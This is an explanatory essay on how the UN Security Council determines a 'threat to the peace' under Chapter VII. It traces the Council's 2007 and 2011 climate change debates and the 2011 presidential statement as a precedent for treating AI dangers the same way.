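# Climate change in the UN Security Council as a precedent for declaring AI a threat to the peace

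## How the Security Council declares a threat to the peace

The Security Council is the United Nations body that can impose sanctions on countries and authorise the use of force. It may do so only after finding that a "threat to the peace", or something worse, exists. The Council has discussed climate change many times since 2007 but has never made that finding about it. In 2023 it began to hold meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the same question of whether it could, and would, treat a danger from AI as a threat to the peace. Its record on climate change is evidence of how it handles a danger that comes from ordinary economic activity. Most of the arguments on both sides depend on a few articles of the UN's founding treaty and on how the Council votes.

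### What the Charter allows

Under Article 24 of the 1945 United Nations Charter, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. This responsibility is not exclusive, and the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, may also discuss peace and security. Article 13 also gives the Assembly the task of promoting cooperation in economic, social and health matters. This division of labour gives rise to the forum objection, the argument that a question belongs to another UN body. However, the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, while all members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

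The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, the Council must first formally find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. This finding is called a determination. A breach ordinarily means that fighting has broken out, and aggression that one state has attacked another. A threat to the peace is the lowest of the three conditions and can exist before any fighting starts.

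After a determination the Council may simply make recommendations. It may also go much further:

- Under Article 40 it can first call on "the parties concerned" to accept provisional measures, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops, to stop the situation getting worse.
- Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force. The Charter's examples include cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations.
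- Under Article 42 it can turn to military force, including blockades, if it considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so.

The Council has read Article 41 broadly. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, includes arms embargoes and travel bans under this article, but also the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and a fund to compensate the victims of an invasion. Under Article 42, the Council authorises others to use force. The drafters had expected states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever did.

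Article 2(7) of the UN Charter helps to explain why governments are so careful about when the Council makes this finding. It bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. How a country generates its electricity is normally a domestic matter. If the Council determined that the resulting emissions were a threat to the peace, the country would have a much weaker case for objecting to intervention on that ground.

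### Why the phrase has no definition

The Charter's drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined. The committee on enforcement at the 1945 San Francisco conference explained why in a report by the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, printed in the United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945).

The committee mainly debated aggression. Several delegations wanted to list acts that would automatically trigger Council intervention and let the Council judge all other cases. The proposal had considerable support, but a majority rejected it. They reasoned that methods of war were changing too fast for any list to be complete, that the Council would tend to take unlisted acts less seriously, and that an aggressor could exploit the omissions. Automatic action also risked premature enforcement. The committee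 therefore left the Council "the entire decision" as to what counts as a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

A drafting group then drafted a version that left the Council free to decide whether to take enforcement action against a threat, but required it to act against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The committee found this too rigid as well and adopted, by 35 votes to 1, wording close to the present Article 39. But it recorded a shared understanding that flagrant aggression called for immediate enforcement, and that the Council's freedom not to act applied above all to "the presumption of a threat of war".

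Both sides of the climate dispute can find support in this history. The committee refused to limit the Council to dangers foreseeable in 1945, but its members had the threat of war in mind, and nothing in their reasoning suggests that they were thinking of droughts or rising seas.

*General Assembly Resolution 3314*, adopted in 1974, defines aggression and recommends the definition to the Council as guidance. No comparable definition exists for "threat to the peace". The legal scholar De la Serna Galván notes that the Charter doesn't explicitly limit how the Council may interpret the phrase, but argues that the Council must still follow the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and the UN's purposes and principles. Article 24 of the Charter does require the Council to act in accordance with those purposes and principles. But the Charter provides no appeal against a determination, or against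 a refusal to make one.

In *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, Al-Jbori (2026) argues more harshly that because five states can veto any determination, what counts as a threat depends in practice on what suits them. This is more convincing as an explanation of why the Council doesn't declare a threat than of why it does, since any one of the five can block a determination but needs eight other votes to obtain one.

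### Nine votes, the veto and its limits

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision on substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, which is called a veto. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if nine other members vote for it, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains.

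Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, not in those under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a determination about its own conduct, so China and the United States, the two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, could each veto one about their emissions.

Decisions on procedural matters need nine votes, and no member can veto them. In the UN's first years, members often disagreed about which matters were procedural and sometimes held a separate vote to decide. Adding an item to the agenda, convening a meeting and inviting outside speakers are now settled as procedural, according to *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), an analysis by Security Council Report, an independent research group that follows the Council. A permanent member that thinks climate change does not belong in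 the Council can therefore object to a debate on it but cannot prevent the debate by itself.

A proposal to hold a meeting may also fail to get the nine votes it needs. Members usually settle the agenda informally, but when they can't, they hold a procedural vote, which can be close. Of the twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between December 2014 and February 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine votes.

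Presidential statements need consensus, so any of the fifteen members, elected or permanent, can block one. The Council's president, a role that rotates monthly among the members, issues them in the Council's name. A member that joins the consensus can still put its reservations on record. Venezuela did this in August 2015, when it joined the consensus on a statement about Syria and then distanced itself from the text (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, *Dissociation by Venezuela from a presidential statement on Syria*).

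Presidential statements require consensus, so they need the consent of more states than a resolution does, even though they carry less weight. A resolution can pass even if six members abstain or six elected members vote against it. Statements have also become rare. The Council issued an average of 46 a year from 1994 onwards, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012). In 2025 it adopted eight, along with 44 resolutions, according to the United Nations.

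### The Council's outputs in order of weight

The Council can respond to a problem in many ways, from an informal conversation to a blockade. Six steps along that range are enough to show how far it has gone on climate change and AI.

| Step | What it takes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Informal meeting | A Council member willing to organise it | Members hear from states, organisations and experts; the Council decides nothing |
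| Open debate | Agreement on the agenda or, failing that, nine votes with no veto | Council members and other states put their positions on the official record |
| Presidential statement | Consent of all fifteen members | Records a common position and may include requests, for instance for a report |
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Sets out the Council's formal position; binds states where it contains a binding decision |
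| Resolution with a determination | Nine votes and no veto | Adds the finding that a threat to the peace, breach or act of aggression exists |
| Chapter VII measures | Nine votes and no veto | Impose sanctions or other duties, or authorise force |

The Council's informal meetings are usually "Arria-formula" meetings, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in the early 1990s. Open debates are formal sessions in which any UN member may ask to speak. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to its working methods, distinguishes them from plain "debates", in which states outside the Council may ask to speak only if they have a direct concern or special interest. Open debates are therefore valuable to small island states, which seldom hold a Council seat.

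The last three rows of the table have the same voting rule, so a determination is procedurally no harder to adopt than a resolution that only expresses concern. But states are more afraid of what might follow a determination, and a permanent member may veto one even if it would accept the milder text.

The Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists without imposing any measures, as it did in 2014 over the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. This may do little to reassure a government that worries about precedent, because the determination meets the hardest legal condition for later sanctions.

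The table ranks political weight, but legal force is disputed. CFR Education's *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, a teaching text, treats presidential statements as not legally binding. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue instead that the force of a Council decision depends on its content, not its format, and point out that the word "resolution" does not appear in the Charter. Their examples include a 2015 statement in which the Council demanded that the armed group Boko Haram stop fighting and disarm. They concede that the Council puts most of its mandatory provisions in resolutions, because governments see resolutions as more authoritative. The ranking is therefore still a good guide to what states think they are agreeing to.

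### The 1992 summit statement

The Council first met at the level of heads of state and government on 31 January 1992. At that meeting, fifteen years before its first climate debate, it connected the environment with threats to peace. Heads of state or government from all five permanent members took part.

The statement they agreed, issued as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), says that non-military sources of instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields have become ...". This superficially resembles the finding that small island states later sought.

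The passage had no legal effect, partly because of its format. It also names a whole class of problems without determining, under Article 39, that any particular threat exists, so it imposes no measures and creates no duties for states. In the next sentence, the leaders said the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", should give these problems the highest priority. In effect, they called ecological instability a threat and, in the same paragraph, accepted the objection that the Security Council was the wrong forum for it.

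The Council's members promised to act on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not on ecology. In the same document, they wrote that the spread of such weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and they committed themselves to prevent the spread of the relevant technology and to take "appropriate action to that end". This passage was not a Chapter VII decision either.

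The Council later made full determinations about terrorism and weapons proliferation in general, which shows that a determination does not have to name a country or a war. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, treated international terrorism as a threat to the peace and required every state to stop the funding of terrorism. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace and required every state to keep these weapons from non-state groups. The United Nations classes both dangers as "potential or generic threats".

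### Why climate change is a test case

Terrorism and weapons proliferation are global problems, but specific people plan the attacks and buy the centrifuges. Climate change has three properties that make it harder to fit into Chapter VII.

Climate change harms many countries at once and usually affects peace and security through several intermediate steps. For example, the rains fail, herders move their animals, and they clash with farmers over land. At any of these steps, weak government or an old feud may matter more than the weather. This makes it hard to attribute any one conflict to climate change, and so hard to say where the Council should act.

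Climate change is an agentless threat, meaning a danger that no identifiable state or group is deliberately causing. Greenhouse gases come from almost every country, mostly through lawful activities such as heating, farming and transport. Sanctions need a target, and Article 40 is addressed to "the parties concerned", which for climate change would include every member of the Council.

Much of the harm from climate change lies in the future. Its size depends partly on future emissions, and the worst of it may come decades after any vote. Under Article 39 the Council determines the "existence" of a threat, so a reluctant government can argue that the danger is still only a forecast. That argument has limits, because every threat is partly a forecast. For example, no terrorist group had ever used a nuclear weapon when the Council adopted resolution 1540.

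## The 2007 debate: does climate change belong in the Council?

The Council held its first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. Britain proposed the debate and chaired it as the Council's president that month. In his *Letter dated 5 April 2007*, the British ambassador to the UN, Emyr Jones Parry (2007), set out the terms that members had agreed two days earlier. The debate would be open and have "no formal outcome", meaning the Council would hear speeches but adopt nothing.

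Two groups of developing countries protested in writing anyway. Cuba's Ileana Núñez Mordoche (2007) wrote *Letter dated 12 April 2007* for the Non-Aligned Movement, which had 118 members. She objected to the Security Council's "continued and increasing encroachment" on the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for economic and social questions. The Group of 77 and China (2007) made the same complaint at greater length in their *Letter dated 16 April 2007* and hoped the debate would not "create a precedent". The Group of 77 is the UN's largest bloc of developing countries and then had about 130 members.

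The Council adopted the agenda without any member forcing a vote on whether to hold the debate, according to the verbatim record, published as the UN Security Council's *5663rd meeting* (2007) for the morning and *5663rd meeting (Resumption 1)* (2007) for the afternoon. The British chair counted 55 participants, 40 of them from outside the Council, and believed this was a record for such a debate.

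### What Britain argued

Jones Parry attached a concept paper to his letter. It begins with a dilemma. Countries must grow their economies, because poverty and disappointed hopes breed conflict. Growth takes energy, much of which will come from fossil fuels, and the emissions create new risks of conflict. The British listed six:

- **Borders:** melting ice and rising seas could redraw coastlines, submerge island states and cause disputes over maritime zones.
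- **Migration:** some estimates suggested that up to 200 million people could be displaced by the middle of the century.
- **Energy supplies:** countries might have to change their sources of energy suddenly, for example where glacier melt disrupts hydroelectric power.
- **Other shortages:** fresh water might fall by at least 20 to 30 per cent in some regions while populations grew.
- **Strain within societies:** slower development could widen inequality between ethnic or other groups.
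- **Humanitarian crises:** extreme weather could overwhelm weak governments.

The British wrote that the immediate causes of war would probably remain power struggles, ideology, ethnic tension and severe inequality, and that climate change could make these worse. They also said that emissions cuts were outside the Council's mandate and belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate on the climate.

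The British Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the morning session and spoke twice for her government. She argued that the Council's job includes preventing conflict, that an unstable climate will "exacerbate some of the core drivers of conflict", and that the Council should therefore understand it. She denied any wish to "pre-empt the authority" of the bodies deciding what to do about climate change, and mentioned that she had been Britain's lead negotiator under the climate convention for five years.

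In her second statement, Beckett took up a phrase from a report published the day before by a group of retired American admirals and generals, who called climate change a "threat-multiplier for instability". A threat multiplier worsens existing causes of conflict rather than being a threat in itself. The idea made it easier to bring climate change into the Council, but it is an awkward basis for a determination. If climate change only makes other threats worse, the Council can make its determination about those threats, such as a civil war, and treat the climate as background.

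UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon offered scenarios that he called "alarming, though not alarmist". Floods and droughts could polarise societies and weaken the state's ability to settle conflicts peacefully. Extreme weather could bring destabilising humanitarian emergencies. Migration could deepen tensions, especially in regions that already had many refugees, and shortages of food and water could turn peaceful competition into violence. Ban conceded that these were "only possible scenarios", but argued that the UN could not wait to see whether they came true.

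Speakers gave few actual cases. Ghana's delegate reported that Fulani herdsmen in his country were arming themselves with assault rifles to confront farmers whose crops their cattle had damaged, and Denmark's delegate cited the war in Darfur. Some of the other evidence was poor. Italy's minister warned that environmental decline linked to climate change might displace 50 million people by 2010. The Dutch minister gave the same figure, but said it did not take climate change into account. The delegate of Solomon Islands listed a recent tsunami among the harms, although earthquakes cause most tsunamis.

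### The legal objections

The objectors objected to the Council taking up climate change, partly because they thought the Charter kept the subject out of the Council and partly because they expected the Council to handle it badly or unfairly. Few of them disputed the science, and Egypt's delegate said there was no room for doubting the dangers.

Pakistan's Farukh Amil, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, argued that the Security Council was distorting the Charter by taking up climate change. He said climate change was a question of sustainable development, which belongs to the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. He added that states had made a binding treaty on climate change, in which "No role was envisaged for the Security Council".

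Dumisani Kumalo of South Africa, which had a seat on the Council, said that the Council's mandate "does not authorize it to deal with such matters". Russia's Vitaly Churkin asked members to avoid "panicking and overdramatizing the situation", named five other forums, and said the Council should deal only with questions directly related to its mandate.

This argument proves less than its supporters thought. The Charter gives responsibility for development to other bodies, but it doesn't say that a development problem can never also threaten the peace. And the climate convention could not take away powers that the Charter had given the Council. The objectors had a better case on the harder question of whether climate change threatens the peace at all. Kumalo said that the examples he had given of climate harm in Africa "do not as yet directly threaten international peace and security", which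 left open the possibility that they would later.

India's Nirupam Sen made the most precise legal argument of the day. He called it obvious that "climate change is not a threat in the context of Article 39", and also ruled out measures under Article 41. His reason was that the predicted catastrophes were too uncertain for anyone to meaningfully discuss the border disputes or migration that might follow. He said the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, presented a political argument as the result of objective modelling. He argued that treating "an uncertain long-term prospect" as a security threat would amount to "an informal amendment of the Charter". Venezuela's delegate asked for "the strictest interpretation" of Article 39 and added that energy policy was a matter for sovereign states.

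Sen's point about uncertainty was stronger than his point about amendment. The Charter doesn't define "threat to the peace", so the Council can apply the phrase to something new without an amendment. But a member that finds the forecasts unconvincing has a fair reason to vote against determining that such a threat exists.

Some American conservatives shared his doubts. The Nautilus Institute's *Security Council open debate*, a collection of documents on the meeting, quotes an article by Brett Schaefer and Ben Lieberman of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. They called the security effects of climate change speculative and said these effects would pose no immediate threat for decades. They opposed even a debate, because debates often lead to decisions and only a Council decision could compel states to act on global warming.

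### The political objections and the duty of rich countries

China's Liu Zhenmin conceded that climate change "may have certain security implications", but called it essentially an issue of sustainable development. He said the Council lacked the expertise to handle it and was the wrong place for decisions that needed wide participation. Sudan's delegate, speaking for the African states, warned against moving questions that concern everyone to a body where a few countries have the final say. Qatar, then an elected member, blamed "imbalances" in the Council's "power hierarchy".

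The Council could remedy its lack of expertise. Liechtenstein's delegate suggested that UN agencies brief it, as they could on any technical subject. The complaint about membership was more serious, since only an amendment to the Charter can change who holds a permanent seat. It was also odd coming from China, whose own veto is part of the imbalance.

A dispute over who should act first and who should pay lay behind these complaints. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but those that did most to cause the problem, and have the most money and technology, must do more and act sooner. States adopted the principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio and wrote it into the climate convention. Because of this principle, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement under the convention, set emissions targets only for developed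 countries.

Speakers explained the principle in different ways. Brazil's delegate said each country should contribute to the solution in proportion to its contribution to the problem. Argentina's delegate stressed resources as well as blame, since the countries with the highest emissions were also the best equipped to cope with the results. Sen said countries with high emissions per person owed the others a debt because they had used more than their share of the planet's capacity to absorb carbon.

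Developing countries feared that this distinction would disappear in the Security Council. Egypt's delegate called the debate an attempt by developed countries to "shrug off their responsibilities" and complained that some of them wanted to call those responsibilities merely "shared". Britain had given some reassurance in its concept paper, which cited the principle and left emissions to the convention.

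But the fear was reasonable. Every permanent member except China was on the convention's list of countries that had to take the lead. In the Council, each of them could veto any new duty on itself and still vote to impose duties on others.

Kumalo also applied the principle to security, saying that if the largest historical emitters failed to do their part, the result could "indirectly contribute to instability". He therefore accepted much of Beckett's reasoning about conflict but denied that the Council should act on it.

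Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Climate Change* describes how China and Russia continued to complain of encroachment. In December 2021, its *Climate Change and Security* still listed both as sceptics, along with India. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Russia also questioned whether the Council was the right forum.

### The replies

Robert Aisi of Papua New Guinea, speaking for eleven Pacific island states, said that the dangers they faced were no less serious than those facing peoples "threatened by guns and bombs". He appealed to the responsibility to protect, stretching a principle that world leaders had endorsed in 2005 for genocide and other mass atrocities.

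His requests were more modest. The islands wanted the Council to keep climate change "under continuous review" and to consider what happens to a state's sovereignty and legal rights when its land disappears. They did not expect it to join the emissions talks. These requests partly answered the charge of encroachment, because emissions negotiations were not designed to settle the status of a submerged country.

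Tuvalu's Afelee Pita went further, asking the Council to treat environmental decline "as a security issue in itself", and not only where it might lead to armed conflict. In effect, he rejected the idea that climate change is only a threat multiplier. He said his country was fighting a war in which the weapons were "chimney stacks and exhaust pipes". But he also said that Tuvalu had no army and would threaten nobody even if it suffered the full consequences of climate change. This point is morally powerful but legally awkward, because Article 39 is about peace, and a state can vanish without any breakdown of peace between states.

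In some of the harshest language of the day, Namibia's Kaire Mbuende described greenhouse gas emissions as "low-intensity biological or chemical warfare" and accused developed countries of waging "an unprovoked war". He said that those responsible were known and that it was time to hold them accountable. Yet he sided with the Group of 77 on which forum should handle the problem, arguing that environmental bodies could deal with it best. He wanted a mechanism to make states keep their treaty promises and intended to propose it elsewhere in the UN.

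His speech complicates the description of climate change as an agentless threat. Nobody emits carbon dioxide to spread deserts in Namibia, but it is possible to identify the countries that emitted the most. Naming them didn't make Council action more likely, because several had a veto.

Singapore's Vanu Gopala Menon took a middle position. He admitted that it was "notoriously hard" to measure how much each factor contributes to a conflict, but thought it "obvious to all but the wilfully blind" that climate change would eventually affect international peace and security. He thought the Council should have some role, though not the leading one. He told the General Assembly to stop complaining about encroachment and hold a high-level meeting of its own.

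Congo's Basile Ikouebe, whose country was on the Council, shared the concerns of the Group of 77 but still expected the Council "to sound an alarm bell" while other bodies drew up the rules and strategies. This was probably the best reply to the objection that the Council was the wrong forum, because a warning takes no decision away from the General Assembly. It would not have satisfied governments worried about what might follow the warning.

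### Where the permanent members stood

France's Jean-Marc de La Sablière agreed that the Council was "certainly not the number one forum", but said that "institutional squabbling" was out of place when so much was at stake. He described extreme weather, mass displacement by rising seas, food crises and health risks as "convincing evidence of the threat to peace posed by climate change". No other permanent member came so close to the wording of Article 39. Yet he asked only that the UN Secretariat include climate change in its risk analyses and that the Council consider resource depletion when it helps to settle conflicts.

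Alejandro Wolff of the United States avoided saying whether the Council was the right forum for climate change. He said that climate change "clearly presents serious challenges" but did not call it a threat to the peace. He listed American spending on energy technology and noted that the climate convention and "other venues with appropriate mandates" were already dealing with the subject. On security, he advised helping states govern themselves well, because well-governed states can cope better with change.

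Judging by their speeches, nine of the fifteen members welcomed some role for the Council: Belgium, Britain, Congo, France, Ghana, Italy, Panama, Peru and Slovakia. China, Indonesia, Qatar, Russia and South Africa opposed a continuing role, and the United States took no side. If members had voted as they spoke, the nine would have been exactly enough to win a procedural vote on the agenda, but China or Russia could have vetoed a determination.

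### Whether anyone asked for a determination

Only India and Venezuela mentioned Article 39, and both did so to argue against the Council's involvement. No speaker explicitly asked for a determination.

Micronesia's Jeem Lippwe came closest, saying that the Council should "formally recognize that climate change is a threat falling within its mandate". He wanted the Secretary-General to then identify the regions at risk and suitable responses, and the Council to keep the subject under consideration. Formal recognition would have been a large step towards a determination, and perhaps would have amounted to one if the Council had put it in a resolution with the right wording. But Lippwe did not mention Chapter VII. He cited Article 99, which allows the Secretary-General to bring possible threats to the Council's attention. Pita asked for a resolution, but only to urge the Secretary-General to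 convene a summit of world leaders.

The agreement to adopt nothing explains some of this restraint. Another reason is that the supporters wanted attention and better information, and had little use for the powers that a determination would give the Council. Denmark's delegate, who welcomed the debate, said that traditional security instruments "cannot mitigate climate change". Nobody suggested whom the Council might sanction or for what.

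### What the meeting changed

Jones Parry told reporters before the meeting that holding it was important in itself, according to Inter Press Service. Panama's delegate cited as a precedent the Council's 2000 debate on the effect of HIV/AIDS on peace and security in Africa. Although no direct action followed that debate, he thought the publicity had done good.

Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* described two further British hopes before the meeting. Britain wanted to show that the Council's members broadly agreed that climate change was serious, and it wanted some recognition that aspects of climate change might threaten international peace and security. It largely achieved the first. It won over many speakers on the second, but the Council as a body gave no such recognition.

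The debate showed that the Council could discuss climate change despite opposition from two permanent members and protests from the two largest groups of developing countries. Governments disagreed about what that meant. Liechtenstein's delegate said that the concept of international peace and security had been broadening for some years and that the debate was "a further step in that evolution". Sen had objected to the same process when he spoke of an informal amendment of the Charter. Both assumed that the Council can widen its mandate gradually through such discussions.

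China tried to prevent that. Liu asked members to treat the meeting as an exception, with no outcome documents and no follow-up. Kumalo said that South Africa attached great importance to Britain's assurance that there would be no outcome or summary. The Council next debated climate change in July 2011.

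## The 2011 debate and the presidential statement

After the 2007 debate ended without an outcome, the Pacific island states took the subject to the General Assembly, which their critics had called the proper forum. The Assembly passed a resolution in 2009, and two years later Germany brought climate change back to the Security Council. On 20 July 2011 the Council adopted its first presidential statement on the subject (S/PRST/2011/15).

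### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted the islands' resolution, *Climate change and its possible security implications* (63/281), without a vote on 3 June 2009. According to Carius, in *Small Islands, Big Effect*, 101 states supported it, and it was the first UN resolution on protecting the climate that the United States co-sponsored.

In cautious wording, states expressed concern that the adverse impacts of climate change "could have possible security implications", according to *Bonn*, a Xinhua news report on the vote. Marlene Moses of Nauru, who spoke for the Pacific islands, told the Assembly that the implications for peace and security were "very real".

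States also invited "the relevant organs of the United Nations" to do more about climate change "within their respective mandates". They did not settle whether the Security Council was one of these organs, so both sides could later cite the resolution. In *Small Islands Win UN Vote On Climate Change Security*, Parsons (2009) noted that the resolution was not binding but thought it might help put climate change on the Council's agenda.

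### The 2009 report and the threat multiplier

The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report, and Ban Ki-moon delivered it that September as document A/64/350. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, described it as a review of governments' views and of existing research (IISD (2009)). Ban identified five channels through which climate change could affect security, which the Wilson Center's *Climate Change Is a Critical Security Issue for United Nations* lists:

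- Climate change harms people who are already vulnerable.
- It slows economic development.
- People cope in uncoordinated ways, by migrating or by fighting over scarce land and water.
- Rising seas displace whole populations and leave them stateless.
- Countries come into conflict as the supply of shared resources, such as rivers, changes.

In the first three channels, climate change is a threat multiplier. It makes poverty, weak government or old feuds more dangerous, and it does more harm where they are already severe. Ban therefore also looked for "threat minimizers", conditions and actions that lower the risk. Italy's delegate gave examples in 2011, including preventive diplomacy, mediation and help with adapting to climate change.

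The other two channels create new threats instead of worsening existing ones. Luxembourg's delegate, drawing on the report in 2011, said that climate change also "gives rise to such new threats" as loss of territory and competition for resources across unclear borders. A population can lose its country to the sea even if there was no earlier conflict. The report therefore gave the islands a better argument than its best-known phrase suggests.

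Sudan's delegate offered the war in Darfur as an example of the first kind. He said the conflict began when herders moved onto farmland after the drought of 1985, and that it had nothing to do with ethnicity. The International Criminal Court had by then issued arrest warrants for Sudan's president over atrocities in Darfur, so the government had a motive to blame drought. Drought may well have made the war more likely, but it doesn't explain how the government chose to fight it.

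### Germany's note and the first draft

Germany held the Council's presidency in July 2011 and circulated a concept note before the debate. Germany proposed in the note to focus on rising seas and food shortages, according to Security Council Report's *Impact of Climate Change Debate* (2011). It also asked how the Council could respond to such dangers within its existing mandate. Japan's delegate thanked the Germans for respecting that mandate. Honduras's delegate called the choice of topics "far too simplistic" because it left out disasters such as hurricanes.

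Unlike Britain in 2007, Germany wanted the Council to adopt a text. Diplomats began negotiating a draft on 8 July. Two days before the debate, Security Council Report reported that some members accepted a debate but wanted to reserve the Council's formal powers for more explicit threats. China in particular opposed any decision for this reason. Others disliked the idea of regular reports from the Secretary-General on climate and security, and the drafters seem to have revised the text to address this objection and made its language more general.

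A presidential statement needs consensus, so any sceptic could block it. Russia rejected an initial Western-backed text that asserted a link between climate change and security, according to Third World Network, an organisation that follows negotiations on behalf of developing countries. The members still had not agreed when the debate opened on the morning of 20 July.

### The debate

Ban spoke early and went further than he had in 2007. He said that climate change not only worsens threats to the peace but "is a threat to international peace and security", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications* (2011). His wording was close to that of Article 39 and went beyond describing climate change as a threat multiplier.

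Nauru's president, Marcus Stephen, spoke for the Pacific island states. He asked for a special representative on climate and security to analyse future dangers, and for an assessment of whether the UN could cope with the resulting disasters. He also said that the climate convention "is and must remain the primary forum" for dealing with climate change. According to Ireland's delegate, the islands argued in their own concept note that the Council should recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security. They were therefore asking for something close in substance to a determination, but not for sanctions or any other use of Chapter VII.

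The American ambassador, Susan Rice, attacked the members blocking a text. She called the Council's failure to agree "more than disappointing", "pathetic", "short-sighted" and "a dereliction of duty", according to UNifeed's *UN / Peace and Security Climate Change* (2011). In 2007 the American delegate had avoided saying whether the Council was the right forum.

Russia's delegate replied that regular Council reviews of climate change would add nothing useful and would further politicise the subject. China's delegate said, as his predecessor had in 2007, that the Council lacked the expertise and broad membership to handle what was basically a development issue. Third World Network counted Brazil, India and South Africa, all then on the Council, among those who wanted the subject left to the General Assembly. Argentina's ambassador made the same objection on behalf of the Group of 77, a bloc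 of developing countries, which titled its press release *Climate Change Is No Business of the Security Council* (2011).

The afternoon speeches in the UN Security Council's *6587th meeting* (2011) contain some better arguments on both sides. Stuart Beck of Palau conceded that the causes of the danger were "novel", but said that its effects endangered the sovereignty and territory of states and so "fit squarely within the Council's traditional mandate". The text of Article 39 supported him, because it doesn't limit what may cause a threat. It was harder to show that a country disappearing under the sea endangers the peace of any other country. New Zealand's delegate supplied that step by pointing out that "whole populations could be on the move".

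Bolivia's delegate accepted that climate change had a security dimension but opposed Council involvement. He pointed out that the largest emitters held permanent seats and vetoes, and asked whether the Council could ever adopt sanctions or reparations against them. He wanted an international tribunal for climate justice. This was a strong objection to having the Council judge emitters, but the island states had asked it only for recognition, an adviser and an assessment.

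Other sceptics thought the threat too distant or too general. Japan's delegate said climate change and armed conflict had to be dealt with over different time spans. Tanzania's delegate saw "an element of security in climate change", but saw one too in most other things that nobody brought to the Council. Mexico's delegate thought climate change was "far from being a threat" to peace in the traditional sense, but that it could require Council action if efforts to limit it failed.

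Island states also disagreed with one another. Barbados's delegate, speaking for the fourteen members of the Caribbean Community, said climate change was an existential threat to some of them, but that the Council should read its mandate strictly and "do a small number of things well". Papua New Guinea's Robert Aisi had argued earlier that afternoon that the Council had taken up HIV/AIDS and development without weakening the UN bodies responsible for them.

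Some of the supporters' evidence was still poor. Estimates of how many people climate change might displace ranged from 200 million to 350 million. South Korea's delegate said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, had predicted that many small island states would disappear by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's 2007 projections of a sea-level rise of less than 60 centimetres by the end of the century. Bangladesh's delegate listed earthquakes among recent disasters in a passage about global warming.

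Members agreed on the statement during the afternoon session. Germany's ambassador, Peter Wittig, read it out while eleven countries were still waiting to speak, and called it "good news". Venezuela's delegate, whose country was among them, called this "inconsiderate". Earlier in the session, Kuwait's delegate had asked the Council, on behalf of the Arab states, not to issue any statement.

### What each phrase concedes

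The Council expresses no concern about climate change in the first five of the statement's eight paragraphs. It begins by reaffirming its responsibility for peace and the importance of preventing conflict, which gave supporters a reason to raise climate change in the Council. In the next paragraph it accepts much of the objection that the Council was the wrong forum, recognising that "sustainable development issues, including climate change" are the responsibility of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council.

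The Council then quotes resolution 63/281, including its description of the climate convention as "the key instrument" and its reference to common but differentiated responsibilities. Developing countries had feared losing that principle if the subject moved to the Council. The Council "notes" the 2009 report without endorsing it and never uses the phrase "threat multiplier".

The sixth paragraph is the nearest the Council came to calling climate change a threat. The Council worries there that "possible adverse effects of climate change may, in the long run, aggravate" what it calls "certain existing threats" to peace. Each qualification gives something away:

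- "Possible" describes the adverse effects themselves. In resolution 63/281, states had treated the adverse impacts as a fact and only the security implications as possible. The Council was therefore more doubtful than the whole UN membership had been two years earlier, although few speakers disputed the science.
- "May, in the long run" leaves open whether any harm to peace will follow and puts it in the distant future. Third World Network attributes the emphasis on long-term effects to the compromise between Germany and Russia. It suits the argument that no threat yet exists for the Council to determine. Kenya's delegate, by contrast, told the Council that drought was already driving people across the border from Somalia.
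- "Aggravate" adopts the multiplier account without its name, so the danger itself has to come from somewhere else.
- "Certain existing threats" limits the claim to some dangers, which the Council does not name, and to dangers that are already present. It leaves out the new threats that Luxembourg's delegate had stressed.

The seventh paragraph, on rising seas, is more favourable to the islands. The Council expresses concern that "possible security implications of loss of territory" may arise, particularly in small low-lying island states. It does not limit this concern to the long run or to existing threats, so it allows that climate change could create a security problem by itself. But "possible" and "may" repeat the same doubt, and "security implications" is vaguer than a threat to peace. The Council also did not address what would happen to the sovereignty of a submerged state, which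 the Pacific islands had asked it to consider in 2007.

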